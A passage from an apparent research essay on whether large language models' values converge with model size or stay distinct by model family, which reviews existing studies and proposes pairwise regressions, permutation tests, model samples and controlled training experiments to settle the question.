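In this pilot, Qwen kept Alibaba's post-training. The later study used Qwen without it, and the two families responded to training about equally, so post-training may have set Qwen apart in the pilot. But the pilot used only 72 pairs of prohibitions, and Qwen 2.5 7B was hard to steer, so its effects were small and noisy. The researchers think this explains part of the difference.

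### Regressions on size and family

Zhang and colleagues cover far more models. They converted the survey answers of all 106 into scores on Schwartz's ten basic values. For each value they fitted the regression

score = β₀ + β₁ log(parameters) + β₂ (post-trained or not) + β₃ (family) + error

Here β₁ is the change in score as models grow, β₂ is the effect of post-training, and β₃ is a constant amount for each family. For closed models, the study uses estimated parameter counts. The paper presents the equation but doesn't report the fitted coefficients, so it doesn't show whether size or family has the larger effect.

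The coefficients wouldn't test the whole claim in any case. Suppose a tenfold increase in parameters raises the score for security by 0.05, and Llama models score 0.10 higher than Qwen models of the same size. The equation then predicts a difference of 0.05 between Qwen models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, and 0.10 between a Qwen and a Llama model with 70 billion, so family matters more in this example. But it also predicts a difference of 0.10 between a Qwen and a Llama model with 7 billion, because the gap between families is the same at every size. The equation can capture a size-match effect, but its form rules out any convergence between families as models grow.

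More generally, a shift in scores is weak evidence about how similar models are. This invented example gives scores for three small and three large models on two values.

| | Small models | Large models | Change in average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | +0.2 | unchanged |
| Tradition | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0 | much narrower |

A regression would find an effect of size on security, even though the models don't become more alike on that value, but no effect on tradition, where they do become more alike.

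Scores can also change without affecting value agreement. If a small model scores −0.1, 0 and 0.1 on three values and a large one scores −0.3, 0 and 0.3, two of the three scores differ, but the correlation between the models is 1. This may be common, since Han and colleagues found that larger models often have more pronounced profiles than smaller models in the same family.

A single coefficient for size may not describe the data well either. Zhang and colleagues plotted each model's answers on a two-dimensional map and measured the distance from their centre to the centre of the human answers. Among pretrained models, this distance falls steadily with size across the four GPT-2 models, from 4.8 to 3.1. In Qwen 2.5 it rises from 3.0 at 1.5 billion parameters to 6.4 at 14 billion. It also rises with size in the first generation of Llama, but falls in the second. The exact figures mean little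 because such maps distort distances, but an average over families would hide these opposite trends.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a more flexible regression to 75 observations of language models' decisions on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment in which people made 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. The regression lets both the starting level and the effect of size vary between families. It also accounts for release date and whether a model reasons before answering.

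The estimated differences between families are small but unstable. The standard deviation of the families' starting levels ranges from 0.005 to 0.042, depending on which other variables the regression includes. In the fullest version, the starting levels and the effects of size have a correlation of exactly −1, which usually means there is too little data to estimate the two separately. This is not surprising with only five families.

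Scale and family can also both matter. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models from different providers consistently differ in how much weight they give to concerns such as loyalty. It also finds that every major provider's models move further from a human baseline as they become larger and more capable. They could be moving in different directions, so this doesn't show that they become more alike. The author says the main threat to these findings is the small number of questions and responses.

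### The values that models rank highest

Zhang and colleagues list the three highest-scoring of the ten values for 22 of their models. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B have the same three in the same order: achievement, benevolence and hedonism. Each shares only achievement with a larger model in its own family (Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, respectively).

The next table extends this comparison to the nine listed models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which come from the Llama, Qwen, Hunyuan and GLM families. It treats 3 to 4 billion as one size and 7 to 9 billion as another. The last row compares the leading listed model from each of six companies: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek's chat model, Doubao 1.5 and Kimi K2. The averages are calculated from the published lists. Two random lists would share 0.9 values on average.

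| Pair of models | Number of pairs | Average number of top-three values in common |
|---|---|---|
| Same family and size | 2 | 2.5 |
| Same family, different size | 6 | 1.0 |
| Different family and size | 14 | 1.2 |
| Different families, both 3–4 billion | 5 | 1.8 |
| Different families, both 7–9 billion | 9 | 1.3 |
| Leading models of six companies | 15 | 1.3 |

Here size matters more than family. Models of different sizes share no more top values within a family than across families, while models of the same size from different families share somewhat more. The main exception is Hunyuan 7B, which shares no top value with any other model of its size. Without it, models from different families at 7 to 9 billion parameters would share an average of 2.4 top values.

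This is a size-match effect. The six companies' leading models have no more in common with each other than the models with 7 to 9 billion parameters do, and less than those with 3 to 4 billion do, so there is no sign of a size-level effect.

The published distances from the human average also show that some leading models are far apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro's profile is 1.505 from that average and Doubao 1.5's is 0.536, so the two must be at least 0.969 apart. That is nearly twice the paper's figure for the average distance between people (0.527). Zhang and colleagues also argue that values become more concentrated as models grow, but they mean that a single model's answers vary less between contexts, which doesn't imply that different models agree.

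The top-three lists are weak evidence, because they ignore seven of the ten values and a tiny difference in score can decide which value comes third. The nine smaller models also come from several generations. But the lists show which values come first, and that is closer to value agreement than the persona vectors are. The two datasets conflict on whether family or matching size matters more, and neither shows large models from different families agreeing more than small ones do.

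## What a test of scale against family would need

No study so far has both enough families and a wide enough range of sizes to settle whether family or size matters more. A better test would take a larger sample of models, measure how similar the values of each pair are, and estimate how much of that similarity is associated with family, with size and with other things the two models have in common.

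### The pairwise regression

For each pair of models, the test would fit

similarity = β₀ + β₁ × same family + β₂ × average size + β₃ × difference in size + β₄ × shared post-training + β₅ × gap in release date + error

"Same family" and "shared post-training" are 1 if they apply to the pair and 0 if they don't. Size is the base-10 logarithm of the parameter count, so a model with ten times as many parameters is one unit larger.

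β₁ is how much more alike two related models are than two unrelated models of the same sizes. A positive β₂ means that pairs of large models are more alike than pairs of small models (a size-level effect), and a negative β₃ means that models of similar size are more alike (a size-match effect).

Whether a large Qwen is closer to a large Llama than to a small Qwen depends on all three coefficients. Suppose the two Qwens differ by d units of size, and the large Qwen and the large Llama are equally big. The average size of the two large models is then d/2 higher than that of the two Qwens, and their difference in size is zero, but they don't get the family bonus. They are more alike than the two Qwens when

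d × (β₂/2 − β₃) > β₁

(If only the two Qwens share post-training, the right-hand side becomes β₁ + β₄.)

With invented coefficients of 0.10 for β₁, 0.08 for β₂ and −0.03 for β₃, each tenfold difference in size adds 0.07 to the left-hand side. The Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 72 billion parameters differ in size by a factor of 24, or 1.38 on a log₁₀ scale. That gives 0.097, so family has a slightly larger effect than scale. The models with 0.5 and 72 billion parameters differ by a factor of 144, which gives 0.15, so scale has the larger effect. Because the same coefficients can support either claim, researchers should choose the size gap before they see the data.

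Adding the product of "same family" and average size to the regression would also help, because β₂ would then describe only unrelated pairs. Without this term, β₂ could be positive just because the large members of each family resemble each other.

Neuroscientists already use the same two measures of closeness. Finn et al. (2020) asked whether people with similar test scores have similar brain activity while they watch films. Their "nearest neighbours" model uses the difference between two people's scores, like β₃. Their "Anna Karenina" model uses the average of the two scores, like β₂, and is named after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike while each unhappy one is unhappy in its own way. Working-memory scores were significantly related to similarity in brain activity in 52 of 268 brain regions under the Anna Karenina model, and in only 2 under the nearest-neighbours model.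 High scorers had similar brain activity, while each low scorer's was different. Because the volunteers included many twins and siblings, Finn et al. split them into two groups with no relatives in the same group.

Kim and colleagues' regression on wrong answers is the closest existing analysis for language models, and it includes accuracy as one of its measures of scale. Suppose two models share a company and an architecture, but one is a standard deviation below average in accuracy and the other a standard deviation above. A second pair shares neither company nor architecture, and both models are a standard deviation above average. By the published coefficients, the second pair's higher accuracy adds about 7 percentage points of agreement. If their gap in size is also two standard deviations smaller, that adds another 4. Sharing a company and architecture adds 14 points to the first pair's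 agreement, which is more than the two scale effects combined.

The result differs on a second leaderboard, Helm, whose 71 models include many commercial ones. Higher accuracy adds 16 points to unrelated models' agreement on errors, while a shared company adds only 2. Scale therefore matters much more than family here, although the regression leaves out architecture and parameter count. Accurate models may also agree on errors because the few questions they still get wrong each have one especially tempting wrong answer, a reason that has no counterpart in values.

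### Why pairs are not independent

The 21 models in Mazeika and colleagues' comparison form 210 pairs, but these pairs are not independent, because a model that answers erratically lowers the similarity of all 20 pairs that include it. *Nonparametric Dyadic Quantile Regression* (2026) states the general result that precision with such data usually depends on the number of members, not the number of pairs.

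Ordinary significance tests ignore this dependence and can produce many false positives. Dekker and Krause (2026), in *Permutation tests for Poisson network regression*, simulated networks of 20 to 100 members in which the predictor being tested had no effect. In the worst case, an ordinary test gave a false positive 96% of the time. Their outcomes were counts, such as the number of messages between two people, but similarities between models have the same kind of dependence.

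Kim and colleagues' tables list 60,726 pairs from 349 models and show no correction for pairs that share a model. If the effective sample size were 349, the standard errors would be about 13 times as large. The effect of a shared company would then be less than two standard errors from zero, rather than the 21 it appears to be. This calculation is crude and probably too pessimistic, but much of the apparent certainty may come from counting the same models repeatedly.

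### The label permutation test

The usual remedy is a permutation test, which network researchers call the quadratic assignment procedure. Desmarais and Cranmer (2017), in *Statistical Inference in Political Networks Research*, describe the basic version. With 21 models, it works like this:

1. Put the similarities in a table with one row and one column for each model. Fit the regression and record the coefficient of interest.
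2. Shuffle the models' names, using the same shuffle for rows and columns. GPT-4o's similarities might now carry the name Qwen2.5 0.5B, along with that model's family, size and release date.
3. Fit the regression again and record the new coefficient.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times with different shuffles.
5. Count how often a shuffled coefficient is at least as far from zero as the real one. This share is the p-value.

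Shuffling the models' names keeps each model's similarities together, so an erratic model still has low similarity to every other model. The shuffled tables therefore have the same dependence between pairs as the real one, but the names are unrelated to the similarities.

The test can establish little with only a few models. Four models can be split into two pairs in only three ways. In Liu and colleagues' data, pairing the four models by family gave the most similar pairs, but this would happen one time in three by chance. Six models can be paired in 15 ways, which lowers that chance to about 7%, and eight can be paired in 105 ways, which lowers it to about 1%. With two sizes per family, a study therefore needs at least four families for a difference between same-family and cross-family pairs to reach the usual 5% threshold.

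Testing family while allowing for size takes more care. Shuffling the similarities breaks their link with size as well as with family. Shuffling only the table of family relationships preserves the link with size, but breaks the link between family and the other predictors, such as the tendency of relatives to come out at about the same time. *Double semi-partialling* avoids both problems. Researchers first predict "same family" from the other predictors and keep the residual e, the part that those predictors can't account for. They then shuffle only the rows and columns of e and fit

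similarity = β × shuffled e + γ × other predictors + error

Dekker and Krause also give reasons to compare each coefficient divided by its standard error, because tests that use raw coefficients become unreliable when predictors are correlated. They warn about predictors computed from a property of each member, such as the difference between two researchers' citation counts. Differences in model size and release date are of this kind. The most effective remedy in their simulations was to give each member its own terms for how strongly it tends to connect with others. The false alarm rate then stayed between 3.5% and 7%, and the chance of detecting a real effect rose from at most 32% to at least 99.9%.

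With a term for each model, the regression can no longer estimate β₂, the effect of a pair's average size. That average is half of one model's size plus half of the other's, so the models' terms absorb it completely. Researchers would have to test the effect separately, by checking whether these terms rise with size within each family, and that test would have only 21 data points, one per model.

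### Separating size from family

Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*, show why it helps to compare models within families. They used brain scans of people thinking of original uses for everyday objects, gave 24 language models the same task, and measured how similarly people and models represented the objects. In the default mode network, a set of brain regions involved in creative thought, the similarity rose with parameter count.

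| Models | Number | Correlation between size and similarity to the brain |
|---|---|---|
| All families together | 24 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 only | 5 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 only | 6 | 0.89 |

These figures describe the models after they had read the task but before they answered. After they answered, the correlation weakened across all the models but was 0.95 within Gemma 3. Ismayilzada and colleagues suggest that differences between families partly hide the effect of size.

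Suppose models of three sizes score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, from smallest to largest, in one family, and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 in another. Size predicts the scores perfectly within each family, but the correlation across all six models is only 0.48. The correlation across families can also overstate the effect of size, if one family has both the largest models and the highest scores for unrelated reasons.

Five or six models is a small sample, and the Qwen result depends heavily on the two largest. The study also compares models with people, so it doesn't show whether models grow more like each other. But researchers could apply its method to values by plotting, for each family, every member's average agreement with models from other families against its size. If agreement rises with size in nearly every family, a changing mix of families doesn't explain the overall link between size and agreement.

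### Which models to compare

The sample needs several model families, each with a wide range of sizes and with versions from before and after post-training. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) lists open families that meet both requirements.

| Series | Parameters (billions) | Public versions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32, 72 | Before and after post-training |
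| Gemma 3 | 0.27, 1, 4, 12, 27 | Before and after post-training |
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13, 32 | During pretraining and after each main step of post-training |
| Apertus | 8, 70 | Before and after post-training, with intermediate steps for version 1.5 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 12 | During pretraining only |

The first four series contain 18 models, which form 153 pairs, 38 of them within a family. All 18, counting the original Apertus, came out between September 2024 and September 2025, so release date should matter little. Newer series aren't always better for this test. The pretrained Qwen3.5 models listed in *PACUTE* (2026), for example, range only from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters.

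Comparing pretrained and post-trained versions of models would show when similarity arises. If unrelated models agree only after post-training, their developers' similar aims are the likely cause. If models from the same family are already unusually alike before post-training, the likeness probably comes from pretraining. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, uses part of this design by comparing the pretrained, fine-tuned and final versions of models from seven lineages. It has only one model at each stage of a lineage, so it can't test the effect of size.

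Because pretrained models follow instructions poorly, researchers could first give them all the same value-neutral fine-tuning, as Liu and colleagues did.

Researchers could also use pretraining checkpoints to compare a small, fully trained model with a large model from early in its training that predicts text equally well. If the two agree with other models to the same degree, capability matters more than parameter count. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) already uses such checkpoints for three sizes of OLMo 2, but to study the order in which models acquire skills.

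The sample should also include models with one family's pretraining and another's post-training. If every family had its own distinct post-training, "same family" and "shared post-training" would be identical variables, and no regression could separate their effects. Tulu 3 8B, which combines Llama's pretraining with post-training much like OLMo 2's, would help, as would the Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers.

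Researchers also need to check whether apparently unrelated models are in fact related. One way is to give all the models a multiple-choice exam and compare their wrong answers. On Helm, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. For two Llama models, one of them built from a close relative of the other, the figure was 97%. If an apparently unrelated pair agrees that often, researchers should treat the two as related until someone can explain the agreement. They also need to label small models that were distilled from large ones.

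None of these open models is close to the current frontier. The post-trained part of the comparison could include the leading commercial models, but with benchmark scores as the measure of size. Running the analysis with both measures would be sensible, since Kim and colleagues got different results from them.

### What to measure

Each model should answer every question many times, with the options in both orders. Researchers can then split the answers at random into two halves, correlate the halves to estimate reliability, and use that estimate to correct for noise. Zhang and colleagues' 150,000 queries per model are more than enough for this.

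The correction works poorly for very noisy models. An observed correlation of 0.24 between two models with reliabilities of 0.30 becomes 0.80. But if the reliabilities were really 0.25, the right answer would be 0.96, and if they were 0.35, it would be 0.69. It is better to collect more answers. With k times as many, a reliability of r becomes

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

so raising it from 0.3 to 0.9 takes 21 times as many answers. If a model's reliability stays low even then, researchers should report its results separately.

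The main outcome should be value agreement, because the claim about scale is about agreement. Value-structure similarity should have a separate regression, with scores calibrated against chance, as in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, and layers chosen in advance. If family matters more for structure and size matters more for agreement, that would explain why existing studies conflict.

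The test needs to include many outcomes that are close in importance, because nearly every model will prefer cures to disasters. Finn et al. describe a similar problem with brain scans, where a strong shared response makes individual differences hard to see, and suggest removing the group's average first. Researchers could likewise take each model's utility for an outcome and subtract the average across all models.

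Subtracting the average makes family resemblance easier to detect, but it would hide an effect of size. If large models are close to a common set of values, the subtraction removes what they share and leaves mostly each model's own error. The errors of two unrelated large models need not be more alike than those of two small ones. The test of β₂ should therefore use the original utilities.

Finally, the test should measure choices with consequences as well as stated preferences. Models could choose a task and then have to do it, as in Wang and colleagues' study, or act in scenarios where two values conflict. If large models agree only in their stated preferences, size may affect their questionnaire answers more than their behavior.

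### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what the regression should find if each explanation were the only one at work.

| Explanation | Average size (β₂) | Same family (β₁) | Before and after post-training | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common world | Positive | Smaller among large models | Agreement exists before | Agreement rises most where facts decide the question |
| Common text | Positive if large models learn more from the text | Positive if families use different text | Agreement exists before | Models with the same training text agree, whatever their family |
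| Shared post-training | Near zero if all sizes get the same training | Near zero | Agreement appears after | β₄ is large |
| Measurement noise | Positive, but only before correction | Too low for pairs with a small model | Both, but stronger before | The trend disappears as reliability rises |
| Family inheritance | Near zero | Positive at every size | Shows whether relatives inherit it from pretraining or post-training | Relatives agree even if the developer trained them separately |

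More than one of these explanations is probably true, so the sizes of the coefficients matter more than whether they differ from zero. The regression can't easily show whether models agree because they learn about the same world or because they train on the same text, since both explanations predict that unrelated models agree before post-training and agree more as they get larger.

The claim that scale matters more than family would be wrong if, after correction for noise, a small and a large model from the same family agree more than two large models from different families do. The difference should be larger than chance can explain and should appear at a size gap that researchers chose in advance. The opposite result would refute the claim that family matters more.

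Weaker versions of these claims need their own criteria. The claim that unrelated models grow more alike with size fails if β₂ for unrelated pairs is close to zero or negative. The claim that family matters at all fails if β₁ is close to zero even without β₄ in the regression, since shared post-training may be part of what a family inherits. Both tests need precise estimates. An advantage of 0.02 for large unrelated models, with a margin of error of 0.10, would refute neither claim.

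### Experiments that would show causes

Even a good regression can only show correlations, because developers decide which models to make large and how to train them. To show that size itself makes models agree, researchers would have to change size and keep everything else the same.

The Pythia models come closest to what this test needs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as a set of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. Researchers could give every Pythia model the same post-training and compare the results. But they would need to repeat this with at least one other post-training recipe to test whether models trained with different recipes have more similar values as they get larger.

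The complementary experiment keeps size constant and changes the data. Amber and Crystal, two models from the LLM360 project, both have 7 billion parameters, but their developers trained Amber mainly on ordinary language and Crystal on much more code. A test of values would instead need two collections of text that describe the same facts but differ in moral outlook. If large models trained on different collections still agreed on moral questions as much as models trained on the same one, shared text could not explain their agreement.

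Changing only post-training takes less compute. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes three lines of post-training from the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that uses reinforcement learning without fine-tuning on sample answers. Any differences in the resulting models' values must come from post-training or from chance.

A full experiment could combine two collections of text, three model sizes and two random starting points, which takes 12 pretraining runs. Giving each of these models two kinds of post-training would produce 24 models. The second starting point is needed to show how much two models differ by chance alone. If the largest models had 8 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, each would take about 10²³ operations, or roughly 60% of what Llama 2 13B required. Many research groups can't afford this,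 and 8 billion parameters is still far below the frontier, so any conclusion about frontier models would also depend on the regression.
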